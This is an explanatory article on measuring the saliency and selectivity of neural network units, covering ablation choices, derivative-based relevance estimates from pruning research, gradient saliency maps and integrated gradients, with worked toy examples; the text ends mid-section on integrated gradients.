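# Saliency and selectivity of units in neural networks

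## Two questions about a unit: what it responds to and what depends on it

The saliency of a part of a neural network, or of a part of its input, is how much that part matters for the network's output or error. Selectivity, in the most common sense of the word, is how much more strongly a part of the network responds to some inputs than to others. Both come up mostly in interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. One doesn't reliably indicate the other. For example, a network may not use a neuron to recognise cats even if that neuron is active only for photographs of cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, count the assumption that it does among those that the field too often leaves unchecked. The assumption can fail even in a network of three units.

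A *unit* is any internal part of a network whose activity a researcher can read and change. Its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input, or a list of numbers for larger units. Studies differ in what they count as a unit. In an image classifier, it may be a single neuron or a feature map, which is a grid of neurons that apply the same small filter at every position in the image. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses the word for both. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, a unit may be a neuron, a whole block of neurons, or an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text. It may also be a sparse autoencoder feature, which is a direction in the space of activations that a second network has learned to pick out. The number of units in a model depends heavily on which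 kind is counted. The small language models analyzed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

We can ask what any of these units responds to and what depends on it. To answer the first question, we can run many inputs through the network and record the unit's activations. The second requires an intervention, or at least an estimate of what an intervention would do. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), a review of methods that neuroscience and machine learning share, gives each question its own section. Newer work makes the same distinction. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) studies a network that predicts the activity of DNA from its sequence. It uses activations to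 identify what a unit detects, and a separate relevance score that also reflects how the rest of the network uses the unit. For language models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the input text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text the model produces. Few of the features it scored were high on both measures.

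### A network of three units

In a toy example, a network sorts photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. It computes a cat score by multiplying the activations of three units, A, B and C, by the weights 0, 2 and 3 and adding the results. The output is "cat" when the score is above 4 and "not cat" otherwise. On every cat, all three activations are 1, so the score is 5. On every dog, C is 1 and the other two are 0, so the score is 3, and the network classifies every photograph correctly.

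For the first question, Morcos and colleagues adapted a measure from neuroscience, the *class selectivity index*. One computes the unit's average activation for each class, takes the highest of these averages, and compares it with the average over all the other classes:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-max}$ is the average over the other classes. For a feature map, one first averages the activations over all positions. A value of 0 means the unit is equally active for every class, and a value of 1 means it is active for only one class. Units A and B both score (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. Unit C scores (1 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.

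The index stays between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative, which held for the units in that study. It ignores the size of activations, so a unit with class averages of 0.001 and 0 gets a perfect 1. A dead unit, which is never active, counts as 0. The index also underrates units that carry information about many classes, as Morcos and colleagues point out. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five. Its activation rules out half the classes, yet its index is only about 0.38.

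The usual way to answer the second question is *ablation*, which means replacing the unit's activation with a fixed value, such as zero, and measuring what changes in the output. Setting A to zero changes nothing, because its weight is 0. Setting B to zero lowers the score on cats to 3, so the network misses every cat and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Setting C to zero lowers the score on cats to 2, and the network again misses every cat. So A and B have different effects on the output despite having the same selectivity index, and ablating C, which has no selectivity, lowers accuracy as much as ablating B.

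Ablating units one at a time can also miss units that matter. If the network had a duplicate of B, with the same activations and the same weight of 2, cats would score 7. Removing either copy would leave 5, which is still enough, so each copy would look dispensable. But removing both would make the network miss every cat. Leavitt and Morcos blame this kind of redundancy for some of the conflicts between experiments that remove single units and experiments that remove many. They also note that ablation shows what happens to a network that learned its task with the unit in place, but not whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

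Ablation requires a separate run of the network for every unit, which takes a lot of compute when there are many units. A related measure that takes less compute is the *gradient*, the rate at which an output changes when a pixel, a weight or an activation changes slightly. In the toy network, the gradients of the cat score equal the weights, which are 0 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. Multiplying each gradient by the unit's activation on a cat again gives 0, 2 and 3, although the three activations are equal. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) finds that gradient times activation and activation alone also give different rankings of neurons for Chinese and English in language models. The rankings differ because a neuron can be very active for a language without the model's error depending on it.

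### What goes in the unit's place

Zero is an activation value like any other, even if it seems a natural way to represent a unit's absence. C is at 1 on every photograph, so its average activation is 1, and setting C to its average changes nothing. C is therefore indispensable under zero ablation but irrelevant under average ablation, which researchers usually call mean ablation. B's average is 0.5, and setting B to that value gives cats and dogs the same score of 4, so the network misses every cat. No other constant would help, because B is the only part of the score that differs between the two animals.

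| Unit | On cats | On dogs | Weight | Class selectivity index | Accuracy with the unit at zero | Accuracy with the unit at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains cases like C by distinguishing two ways a replacement value can do harm. In *deletion*, the network loses information that the original activation carried about the input. In *spoofing*, the new value inserts false information, so that later parts of the network process the input as if it were a different one, or end up in a state that never arose in training. C carries no information about cats and dogs on these photographs, so setting it to zero deletes nothing, and all the damage comes from spoofing. Li and Janson's remedy is to search for the constant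 that does the least damage and attribute only the remaining damage to the unit. For C, any constant above 2/3 and up to 4/3 leaves every answer unchanged.

Zero ablation is still useful to an engineer who wants to shrink the network by removing C, because it shows that the removal will break the network unless something else supplies the missing 3 points. Someone who wants to know where the network tells cats from dogs can ignore C.

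Averages also depend on the inputs that go into them. Add photographs of empty rooms, as many as there are of cats, and let all three units be at 0 on them. C's average falls to 2/3, the score on cats under average ablation comes to 4, and the network misses them after all. (C's selectivity index moves as well, from 0 to 1/3.)

In real networks, the choice of replacement can change results a lot, and the direction is hard to predict. Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of feature maps from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Replacing the maps with their averages hurt accuracy more than replacing them with zeros. In transformers, zeros are usually expected to do more harm than averages. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components of a transformer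 read from and write to one shared stream of numbers, so replacing an irrelevant component's output with zero can disrupt relevant components in later layers. Its experiments were consistent with this, as maintaining the model's performance took more components when the others were replaced with zeros.

Li and Janson measured the effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary gives something to John and the model has to supply John's name. For the median head or block, replacing its output with the best constant caused 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33% as much as replacing it with its average. If their reasoning is right, most of the damage from zero ablation in that model came from spoofing.

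Replacing activations with zeros can also overstate how well a set of components produces a prediction on its own. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) covers the reverse test, which keeps a small set of components that supposedly produces a prediction and replaces everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the rest was replaced with zeros, and in 3% when it was replaced with activations from a different input. Some of the replaced components had been suppressing the predicted word, and zeros removed that suppression.

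Some findings hold when the replacement value changes. Li and Subramani used zeros for their main experiments, repeated them with averages, and reached the same conclusions. Still, a claim that a unit matters is incomplete without the replacement value.

### Two units that matter only together

A second toy network shows that an unselective unit can matter even without the unlucky choice of replacement that made C matter. It has two units, D and E, each on (1) or off (0), and all four combinations occur equally often. The network always gives the correct output, which is 1 when exactly one unit is on and 0 otherwise.

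D and E are each on for half of the inputs in class 1 and half of those in class 0, so both have a class selectivity index of 0. If D is fixed at 0, the output is 1 whenever E is on, which is correct for two of the four combinations and wrong for the other two. If D is fixed at 1, the network gets the other two right. Accuracy is 50% either way, and no other constant does better, because with D fixed the output can depend only on E, and E alone carries no information about the class. All of the damage therefore comes from deleting the information that D carries. The network needs that information, but it is in the combination of D and E, so a measure computed on one unit at a time cannot detect it.

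Researchers often look for information spread over several units with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A flexible enough probe on D and E would recover the classes perfectly. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, would get at most three of the four combinations right. But a probe can only help answer the first question, what units respond to. A probe trained on unit A in the cat network would identify cats with 100% accuracy, even though nothing depends on that unit.

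### The senses of the two words

Both words name several different quantities. "Saliency" can mean:

- the change in a network's error that comes from deleting one weight, for Le Cun, Denker and Solla in their 1989 work on pruning, the removal of weights to make networks smaller;
- the size of the gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel, for Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*;
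- the relevance of any part of the input to the output, in the family name "saliency methods", which Leavitt and Morcos treat as another term for feature attribution;
- the normalised mutual information between a neuron and a concept (how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, from 0 to 1), for Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*;
- how rare it is among neurons to share that much information with the concept, in the slightly earlier *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026);
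- the pull of a region of an image on the human eye, in research on vision, which is a separate subject.

"Selectivity" can mean:

- how much more strongly a neuron or unit responds to some stimuli or classes than to others, which is the sense from neuroscience and the one behind the index above;
- how far the images that activate a neuron most belong to a single class, which *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also calls a class selectivity index, with a different formula;
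- a neuron's average activation on sentences that contain a concept minus its average on sentences that do not, in the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021);
- one concept's share of a neuron's total saliency over all the concepts under study, in ConceptTracer;
- a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels, for Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*;
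- how well an edit to one property inside a network leaves other properties alone, in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), where low selectivity amounts to what *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls collateral damage;
- how much more an ablation harms one language than another, in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*

Unit A illustrates how much the answers to these two questions can differ. Its saliency for the concept "cat" is 1 by Knauer and colleagues' measure, but the weight that connects the unit to the cat score has a saliency of zero by Le Cun and colleagues' measure. The first value is the maximum because the unit's activation always agrees with the label.

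## Derivatives as estimates of removal, 1988 to 2014

Ablation needs a separate run for every unit, so in the late 1980s researchers who wanted to shrink networks turned to derivatives, which training computes anyway. They used the slope or curvature of the error to estimate the effect of a removal without carrying it out. Much of the later work on saliency, for pixels as well as units, reuses these estimates and has the same weaknesses.

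### A gate on every unit

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, wanted to trim a trained network down to the units it needs. They considered judging a unit by the weights on its outgoing connections and rejected the idea. The effects of large weights can cancel out. The units at the other end may be so close to the limit of their range that more input hardly moves them, or they may have little influence themselves. Or the unit's activation may be nearly constant, in which case a fixed number could do its job. So Mozer and Smolensky defined the *relevance* of a unit $i$ by its removal:

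$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

Here $E$ is the network's error summed over the training examples. Computing relevance directly takes a full pass through the training set for each unit.

To avoid this, they imagined a gate on each unit, a number $\alpha_i$ that multiplies the unit's activation $o_i$ before other units receive it. With the gate at 1 the network runs as usual, and with the gate at 0 the unit is gone. Relevance is therefore the error at $\alpha_i = 0$ minus the error at $\alpha_i = 1$. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives for training by working backwards from the error, also gives the slope of the error at $\alpha_i = 1$, for all units at once. Closing the gate is a step of −1. If the slope stayed the same all the way, the error would change by −1 times the slope, which gives the estimate

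$$\hat\rho_i = -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

The gate is only a device for the derivation, and the chain rule gets rid of it. Other units receive $a_i = \alpha_i o_i$, so

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial \alpha_i} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i}\, o_i$$

With the gate open, $a_i$ is simply $o_i$, and for each training example

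$$\hat\rho_i = -\,o_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial o_i}$$

Estimated relevance is thus minus the activation times the gradient. The minus sign is needed because $E$ is an error. If more activation lowers the error, the gradient is negative and the relevance is positive. The cat score of the earlier toy network is a weighted sum, so the same method estimates its change exactly. For unit B on a cat, the activation times the gradient is 2, and removing the unit lowers the score by 2.

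Like weights, relevance can make a constant unit such as C in the cat network look important, because closing a gate sets the unit's activation to zero.

Mozer and Smolensky tried the estimate on what they called the cue salience problem. They generated ten training patterns for a network with four inputs, one hidden unit and one output. Input 1 always agreed with the correct output, so the network needed nothing else. The other inputs agreed with it less closely or not at all. The results are averages over 100 networks with different random starting weights:

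| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The weights follow the correlations, but the estimated relevance is high only for input 1. Input 2 carries a good deal of information about the answer, and training gave it a sizeable weight, but removing it would change little as long as input 1 is present.

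However, removing input 1 raised the error by 5.36, more than eleven times the estimate. The likely cause is saturation. When a unit is near the limit of its range, closing a gate slightly has little effect, even if closing it completely has a large one.

The ranking was often sufficient for trimming. In another task, a network had to tell eastbound from westbound trains by seven features, and either of two pairs was sufficient. Trimming the inputs from seven to two by estimated relevance left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Random trimming would do so in 9.5% of runs, since only two of the 21 possible pairs were sufficient. Other trimming procedures that Mozer and Smolensky tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

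### Slopes that vanish when training succeeds

The networks learned by minimising the usual quadratic error, the squared difference between output and target. To measure relevance, Mozer and Smolensky instead used the absolute difference, which they call a linear error. A task with one rule and one exception shows why.

The network had four on-off inputs, and its output was supposed to be on when the first two inputs were both on (the rule) or when all four were off (the exception). One of the two hidden units learned the rule and the other learned the exception. The rule accounts for fifteen of the sixteen input patterns, so the rule unit should be far more relevant. With the linear error, its relevance was 1.49, compared with 0.17 for the exception unit. With the quadratic error, the exception unit ranked slightly higher, at 0.033 compared with 0.029 for the rule unit.

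The network always learned the exception last, so that pattern had the largest remaining error at the time of measurement. Suppose the output is still 0.01 away from its target on each of the fifteen ordinary patterns and 0.2 away on the exception. The slope of a squared difference is twice the difference, so the ordinary patterns contribute 15 × 0.02 = 0.3 in total and the exception contributes 0.4. The slope of an absolute difference is 1 however small the difference is, so the ordinary patterns would contribute 15 in total and the exception 1.

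The trouble isn't confined to networks with a stubborn exception. Turning a unit's gate down to a half has the same effect as halving all its outgoing weights. With $w_{ji}$ for the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, this means that

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}}$$

Training ideally ends at a minimum of the error, where the slope with respect to every weight is zero. The sum that estimates each unit's relevance is then also zero, whatever removing the unit would do. The closer training gets to this minimum, the less the slope of the training error reveals about which units matter. Mozer and Smolensky avoided this problem by measuring relevance with an error that training had not minimised.

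### Optimal Brain Damage

The other way around it is to use the curvature. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, worked with single weights, and defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the error that comes from deleting it. They wrote the effect of changing the weights $u_i$ by small amounts $\delta u_i$ as a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on:

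$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \text{higher-order terms}$$

The $g_i$ are the slopes of the error with respect to each weight. The $h_{ii}$ are the curvatures, and the $h_{ij}$ describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on another. For a network with about 2,600 free parameters, the full table of second derivatives has some 6.5 million entries, too many to compute at the time. Le Cun and colleagues simplified the series with three approximations:

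- *Extremal*: training has reached a minimum, so the slopes $g_i$ are zero and the first sum drops out.
- *Diagonal*: the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the effects of deleting each one, so the terms that involve two weights drop out.
- *Quadratic*: the error surface is close enough to a parabola that the higher-order terms drop out.

Only the curvature terms remain. Deleting a weight sets it to zero, which is a change of $\delta u_k = -u_k$, so the saliency of weight $k$ is

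$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\,u_k^2}{2}$$

A backward pass much like the one for the gradient gives all the $h_{kk}$ at about the same cost.

Before this, a common shortcut was to delete the smallest weights first. According to the formula, that goes wrong when a smaller weight has a high enough curvature. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.1 × 4 / 2 = 0.2. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 4 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.5, which is 2.5 times as high even though the weight is a quarter of the size.

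Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 free parameters shared among about 100,000 connections. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest first. Random deletion was so much worse that its curve would not fit on the same chart. They also compared the actual error with the predicted one, which is the sum of the saliencies of everything deleted so far. The two agreed until about 800 parameters, or 30%, were gone, and after that the actual error climbed above the prediction. (With retraining after the deletions, they could remove 60% and keep almost the same performance.)

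They give two reasons for the divergence. Once the small weights are gone, the next deletions remove larger ones, for which a parabola is a worse fit. The neglected terms for pairs of weights also matter more as more weights are deleted. Two weights are enough to show this second problem. Let the error be $(u_1 + u_2 - 2)^2/2$, with both weights at 1, so that the error is zero. Each weight has a curvature of 1 and a saliency of 1/2, and deleting either one raises the error by exactly 1/2, as predicted. Deleting both raises it to 2, twice the predicted 1. Single ablations miss the duplicate of unit B because of the same redundancy.

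Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the terms for pairs of weights. They argue that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. In a network trained on "exclusive or", the function that the toy units D and E compute together, only their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deleted the correct weights every time. According to the survey *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), most current methods that use second derivatives to prune whole filters or channels build on these two methods.

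A layer can be salient for a network's error without being needed for correct classification. Le Cun and colleagues charted the saliencies of an earlier digit network with 10,000 parameters and found, to their surprise, that they could remove its second-to-last layer entirely. The squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

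### How well the estimates predict a removal

Neither early paper checked its estimates against the removal of individual hidden units in a large network. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) did so for feature maps in image classifiers, in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. They rederived activation times gradient from a Taylor series and also noticed the vanishing slope. To solve this, they took the absolute value of the product for each example before averaging. If the product is 1 on one image and −1 on another, the plain average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 1. After training, the score therefore reflects how much the product varies from image to image.

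It isn't obvious that this variation should track the effect of a removal, so the comparison with real removals carries the argument. Molchanov and colleagues removed each feature map in turn, recorded the absolute change in the error, and ranked the maps by it. They then computed how closely other rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. VGG-16, a large image classifier that they had adapted to recognise 200 species of birds, has 4,224 feature maps. AlexNet is an older and smaller classifier, here for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. The agreement within layers was:

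| Ranking of feature maps by | VGG-16, birds | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of activation times gradient | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average activation | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Size of the weights | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Mutual information with the correct class | 0.28 | not reported |

The last row compares what a unit responds to with what depends on it. A map's mutual information with the class was a poor predictor of the effect of removing the map. Activation times gradient did best for the birds, but with a correlation of 0.73 it still misranked many maps, and on ImageNet weight size did about as well.

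The quality of the estimates also varied with depth. In VGG-16, the agreement for activation times gradient was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth. Raw scores were nearly useless for comparing maps in different layers because their typical size changes from layer to layer. Their agreement over the whole network was 0.14, and rescaling the scores within each layer raised it to 0.73.

### From the error on a dataset to the score for one image

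Pruning depends on what a network needs across the whole training set, but explaining a single output requires a score for a single input. The term "saliency map" goes back to work that was still close to pruning. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) applied the idea of saliency from Optimal Brain Damage to inputs, defining an input's saliency as the change in the error when that input is removed. Their network used brain scans with 34,863 usable points to predict how fast people were moving their eyes. The largest group of salient points lay in the visual cortex, in line with other analyses of the same scans.

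First-order estimates were much more accurate here than in the cue salience problem. The map computed from the slope alone was almost identical to the map from actual removals (without retraining), and the error of the estimate shrank as the number of inputs grew. When the output depends a little on each of thousands of inputs, removing one is a small step, so the slope changes little along the way. The estimate can be far off when the output depends on a single input, as it did on input 1, because removing that input is a large step.

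These maps still described a whole dataset. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explained single decisions, and it used the derivative of the classifier's output instead of the error. Each explanation is the gradient of the predicted class probability at the data point. An entry with a large absolute value means the feature is influential, and its sign shows whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the probability.

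In a model that predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations, the gradient for a chemical group called an epoxide was positive for almost all non-steroid compounds that contained one, but slightly negative for almost all steroids that did. Chemists already knew that epoxides do not make steroids cause mutations, but an average over all compounds would have hidden this exception.

Baehrens and colleagues also encountered the problem of vanishing slopes. The gradient is zero where the probability of a class peaks, even if one feature clearly separates that class from its neighbours. They suggest using the second derivative there, as Optimal Brain Damage does for weights. It shows which feature matters but not in which direction, because moving either way lowers the probability. The second derivative doesn't help where the probability is completely flat.

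### Saliency maps for image classifiers

Simonyan and colleagues, who cite Baehrens and colleagues for a similar technique, brought the gradient to deep image classifiers in a preprint of 2013 and a workshop paper of 2014. They start from a classifier so simple that the answer is obvious. Suppose the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels of an image $I$:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

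Then the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is for the class. In a deep network the score is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a weighted sum:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient thus takes the place of the weights, and one backward pass computes it for every pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the one with the largest absolute value:

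$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| w_{ijk} \right|$$

If the three gradients at a pixel are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, its saliency is 0.7. Simonyan and colleagues describe the salient pixels as those that need the least change to affect the score the most.

They used class scores and not probabilities. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability depend on all the scores. Simonyan and colleagues explain their choice in connection with a different technique from the same paper, which generates an image that the network assigns strongly to a class. If one maximises the probability, the image can get there by lowering the scores of other classes instead of raising the score of the class in question. The same mixing affects gradients. With two classes,

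$$\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial I} = P_1(1-P_1)\left(\frac{\partial S_1}{\partial I} - \frac{\partial S_2}{\partial I}\right)$$

so a pixel that matters only for the rival class also lights up. And when the network is 99% sure, the factor in front is about 0.01 and the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Scores have a drawback of their own, though. A pixel that raises the scores of all classes equally is salient for each of them, although it has no influence on the decision.

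Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps by using them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. They sampled the object's colours from the most salient 5% of pixels and the background's from the least salient 30%. A standard segmentation program then separated the object from the background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece. With five guesses allowed per image, the error was 46.4%. The winning system had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on object locations, while this network was trained only on class labels. Their own entry from the year before, which was also trained on locations, had an error of 50.0%.

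The result shows that the gradient tends to be large on the object, but it is weaker evidence that the map shows what the score depends on. Simonyan and colleagues say the map may capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so they relied on the segmentation program to find the rest. Even a perfectly faithful map could fail this test if the network recognised boats by the water around them.

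Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested that possibility by actually removing parts of an image. They slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network's prediction became "tennis ball".

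They also recorded the feature map that was most active in the last convolutional layer. In a picture of a car, that map responded to text on the car, while the classification depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the map responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on the dog. These are only single images, but they show that the most active map in a real classifier can respond to something other than what most influences the classification.

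### DeconvNet and what happens at a ReLU

The same paper by Zeiler and Fergus uses a method called DeconvNet to show which part of an image made a unit active. One keeps the activation of that unit, sets the rest of its layer to zero and sends the result backwards through the network. At each layer on the way down, there are three steps to reverse what the network did on the way up:

1. *Unpool.* Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. DeconvNet puts the value back where the largest one was, from a record made on the way up.
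2. *Rectify.* The network's activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. DeconvNet applies a ReLU again to the signal on its way down.
3. *Filter.* DeconvNet applies the network's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that backpropagation does exactly the same unpooling and filtering when it computes a gradient. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. *Striving for Simplicity* then combined their rules into guided backpropagation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives all three rules in one notation. Let $x$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, $R$ the signal reaching it in the backward pass, and $R'$ the signal it passes on. The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{x>0}$ is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

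$$\text{Gradient: } R' = \mathbb{1}_{x>0}\cdot R$$

$$\text{DeconvNet: } R' = \max(R, 0)$$

$$\text{Guided backpropagation: } R' = \max(\mathbb{1}_{x>0}\cdot R,\; 0)$$

For some example values, the rules give:

| $x$ | $R$ | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, DeconvNet sends a signal through a unit that was off and so contributed nothing to the output. In the second row, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation drop a signal because it is negative, although the unit was on and lowered the output. As *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out, neither method computes a true gradient. The Taylor argument, which connects a gradient to the effect of a change, therefore doesn't apply to their pictures.

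Their sharper pictures helped make these methods popular, but sharpness is a poor reason to trust them. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the image fixed and started the backward pass from a different unit, or from a random mixture of units. The pictures hardly changed, especially in deep layers, even with the plain gradient. They depended mostly on the record of which ReLUs were on and where the maxima were, and the image determines that record, not the chosen unit. Later randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights, raise the same doubt more broadly.

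### Back to hidden units

The maps of Simonyan and colleagues score pixels, not units, but backpropagation passes through every layer to reach the pixels, so it also computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each hidden unit. Multiplying that gradient by the unit's activation gives Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 estimate, with the score of one class in place of the error.

Grad-CAM uses these hidden gradients to produce a coarse heatmap over the image. It averages the gradient over each feature map in a chosen layer, multiplies each map by its average and adds up the results (Bau, 2024, *Salience Maps*).

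The recipe for pixels should not be applied to units unchanged, because it leaves out both the activation and the sign. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect of the first omission with an example about money. Someone has put 100,000 dollars into one investment and 1,000 into another, and a model predicts the capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so another dollar would earn more in the second investment. But of the predicted 115,000 dollars, 105,000 come from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions to the particular result, while the gradient alone gives the effect of a small change.

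In the cat network, unit B has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 2 on any photograph of a dog. Judged by the gradient alone, B matters as much for the dog as for a cat. The product of gradient and activation is 0, which is the correct estimate of the effect of removing B, since setting B to zero changes nothing when it is already zero.

The product can mislead too, because it relies on the slope at a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then goes flat. On the flat part, the gradient and the product are both zero, even though the input produced the whole output.

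Dropping the gradient's sign hides whether a unit raises or lowers the score. Suppose the cat network had another unit, active on some photograph, with a weight of −2. Removing it would raise the cat score by 2 and removing B would lower it by 2, but the absolute gradient is 2 for both. Ancona and colleagues left Simonyan and colleagues' maps out of their comparison because the absolute value makes it impossible to tell evidence for a class from evidence against it.

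For pruning, however, it may be better to ignore the sign of the change in error. Molchanov and colleagues deleted feature maps in order of the true effect of removing them. Accuracy was higher when they started with the maps whose removal changed the error least, in either direction, than when they started with those whose removal lowered it most. Large changes made the network unstable as they accumulated, even when each one alone lowered the error.

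Activation times gradient estimates the effect of replacing a unit's activation with zero, so it gives unit C a value of 3 on every photograph. To estimate the effect of replacing the activation with its average instead, one multiplies the gradient by the activation minus the average. On a cat this gives 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 for C and 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 for B, exactly the amounts by which mean ablation lowers the cat score. The method Mørch and colleagues used for their brain maps already worked this way, because it began by subtracting each point's average over the scans. Attribution patching, a later technique for language models, uses the unit's activation on a different input in place of the average.

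## Attribution to hidden units along a path or over many inputs

Activation times gradient uses the slope at a single point to estimate the effect of removing a unit, so the estimate is inaccurate wherever that slope is unrepresentative. Two other methods use an average slope instead. Conductance averages over the steps between a neutral input and the real one, while distributional influence averages over a chosen set of inputs, such as all photographs of cats. The two methods can give the same unit scores with opposite signs.

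### Saturation

A function *saturates* when a further increase in its input no longer changes its output. Take a hidden unit $y$ that doubles the input $x$, and an output $z$ that follows $y$ up to 1 and no further:

$$y = 2x, \qquad z = \min(y, 1)$$

At $x = 1$, the unit's activation $y$ is 2 and the output $z$ is 1. Setting $y$ to zero would reduce the output to zero, but $y$ is past the point where $z$ stops rising, so the gradient and activation times gradient are both 0.

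Ablating one unit at a time can also fail when several units saturate an output together. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, the sum is 2 and both gradients are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, which shows that it depends on them.

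The slope at the end point can also be too steep. Suppose a ReLU has a threshold of 10, so that it outputs 0.1 for an input of 10.1. The gradient there is 1, and input times gradient is 10.1, about a hundred times the output.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced *integrated gradients* to deal with saturation. The method needs a baseline $x'$, which is usually a black image for an image classifier. One fades the real input $x$ in from the baseline in small steps, computes the gradient of the output $F$ at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies by the total change in the input. For pixel $i$:

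$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

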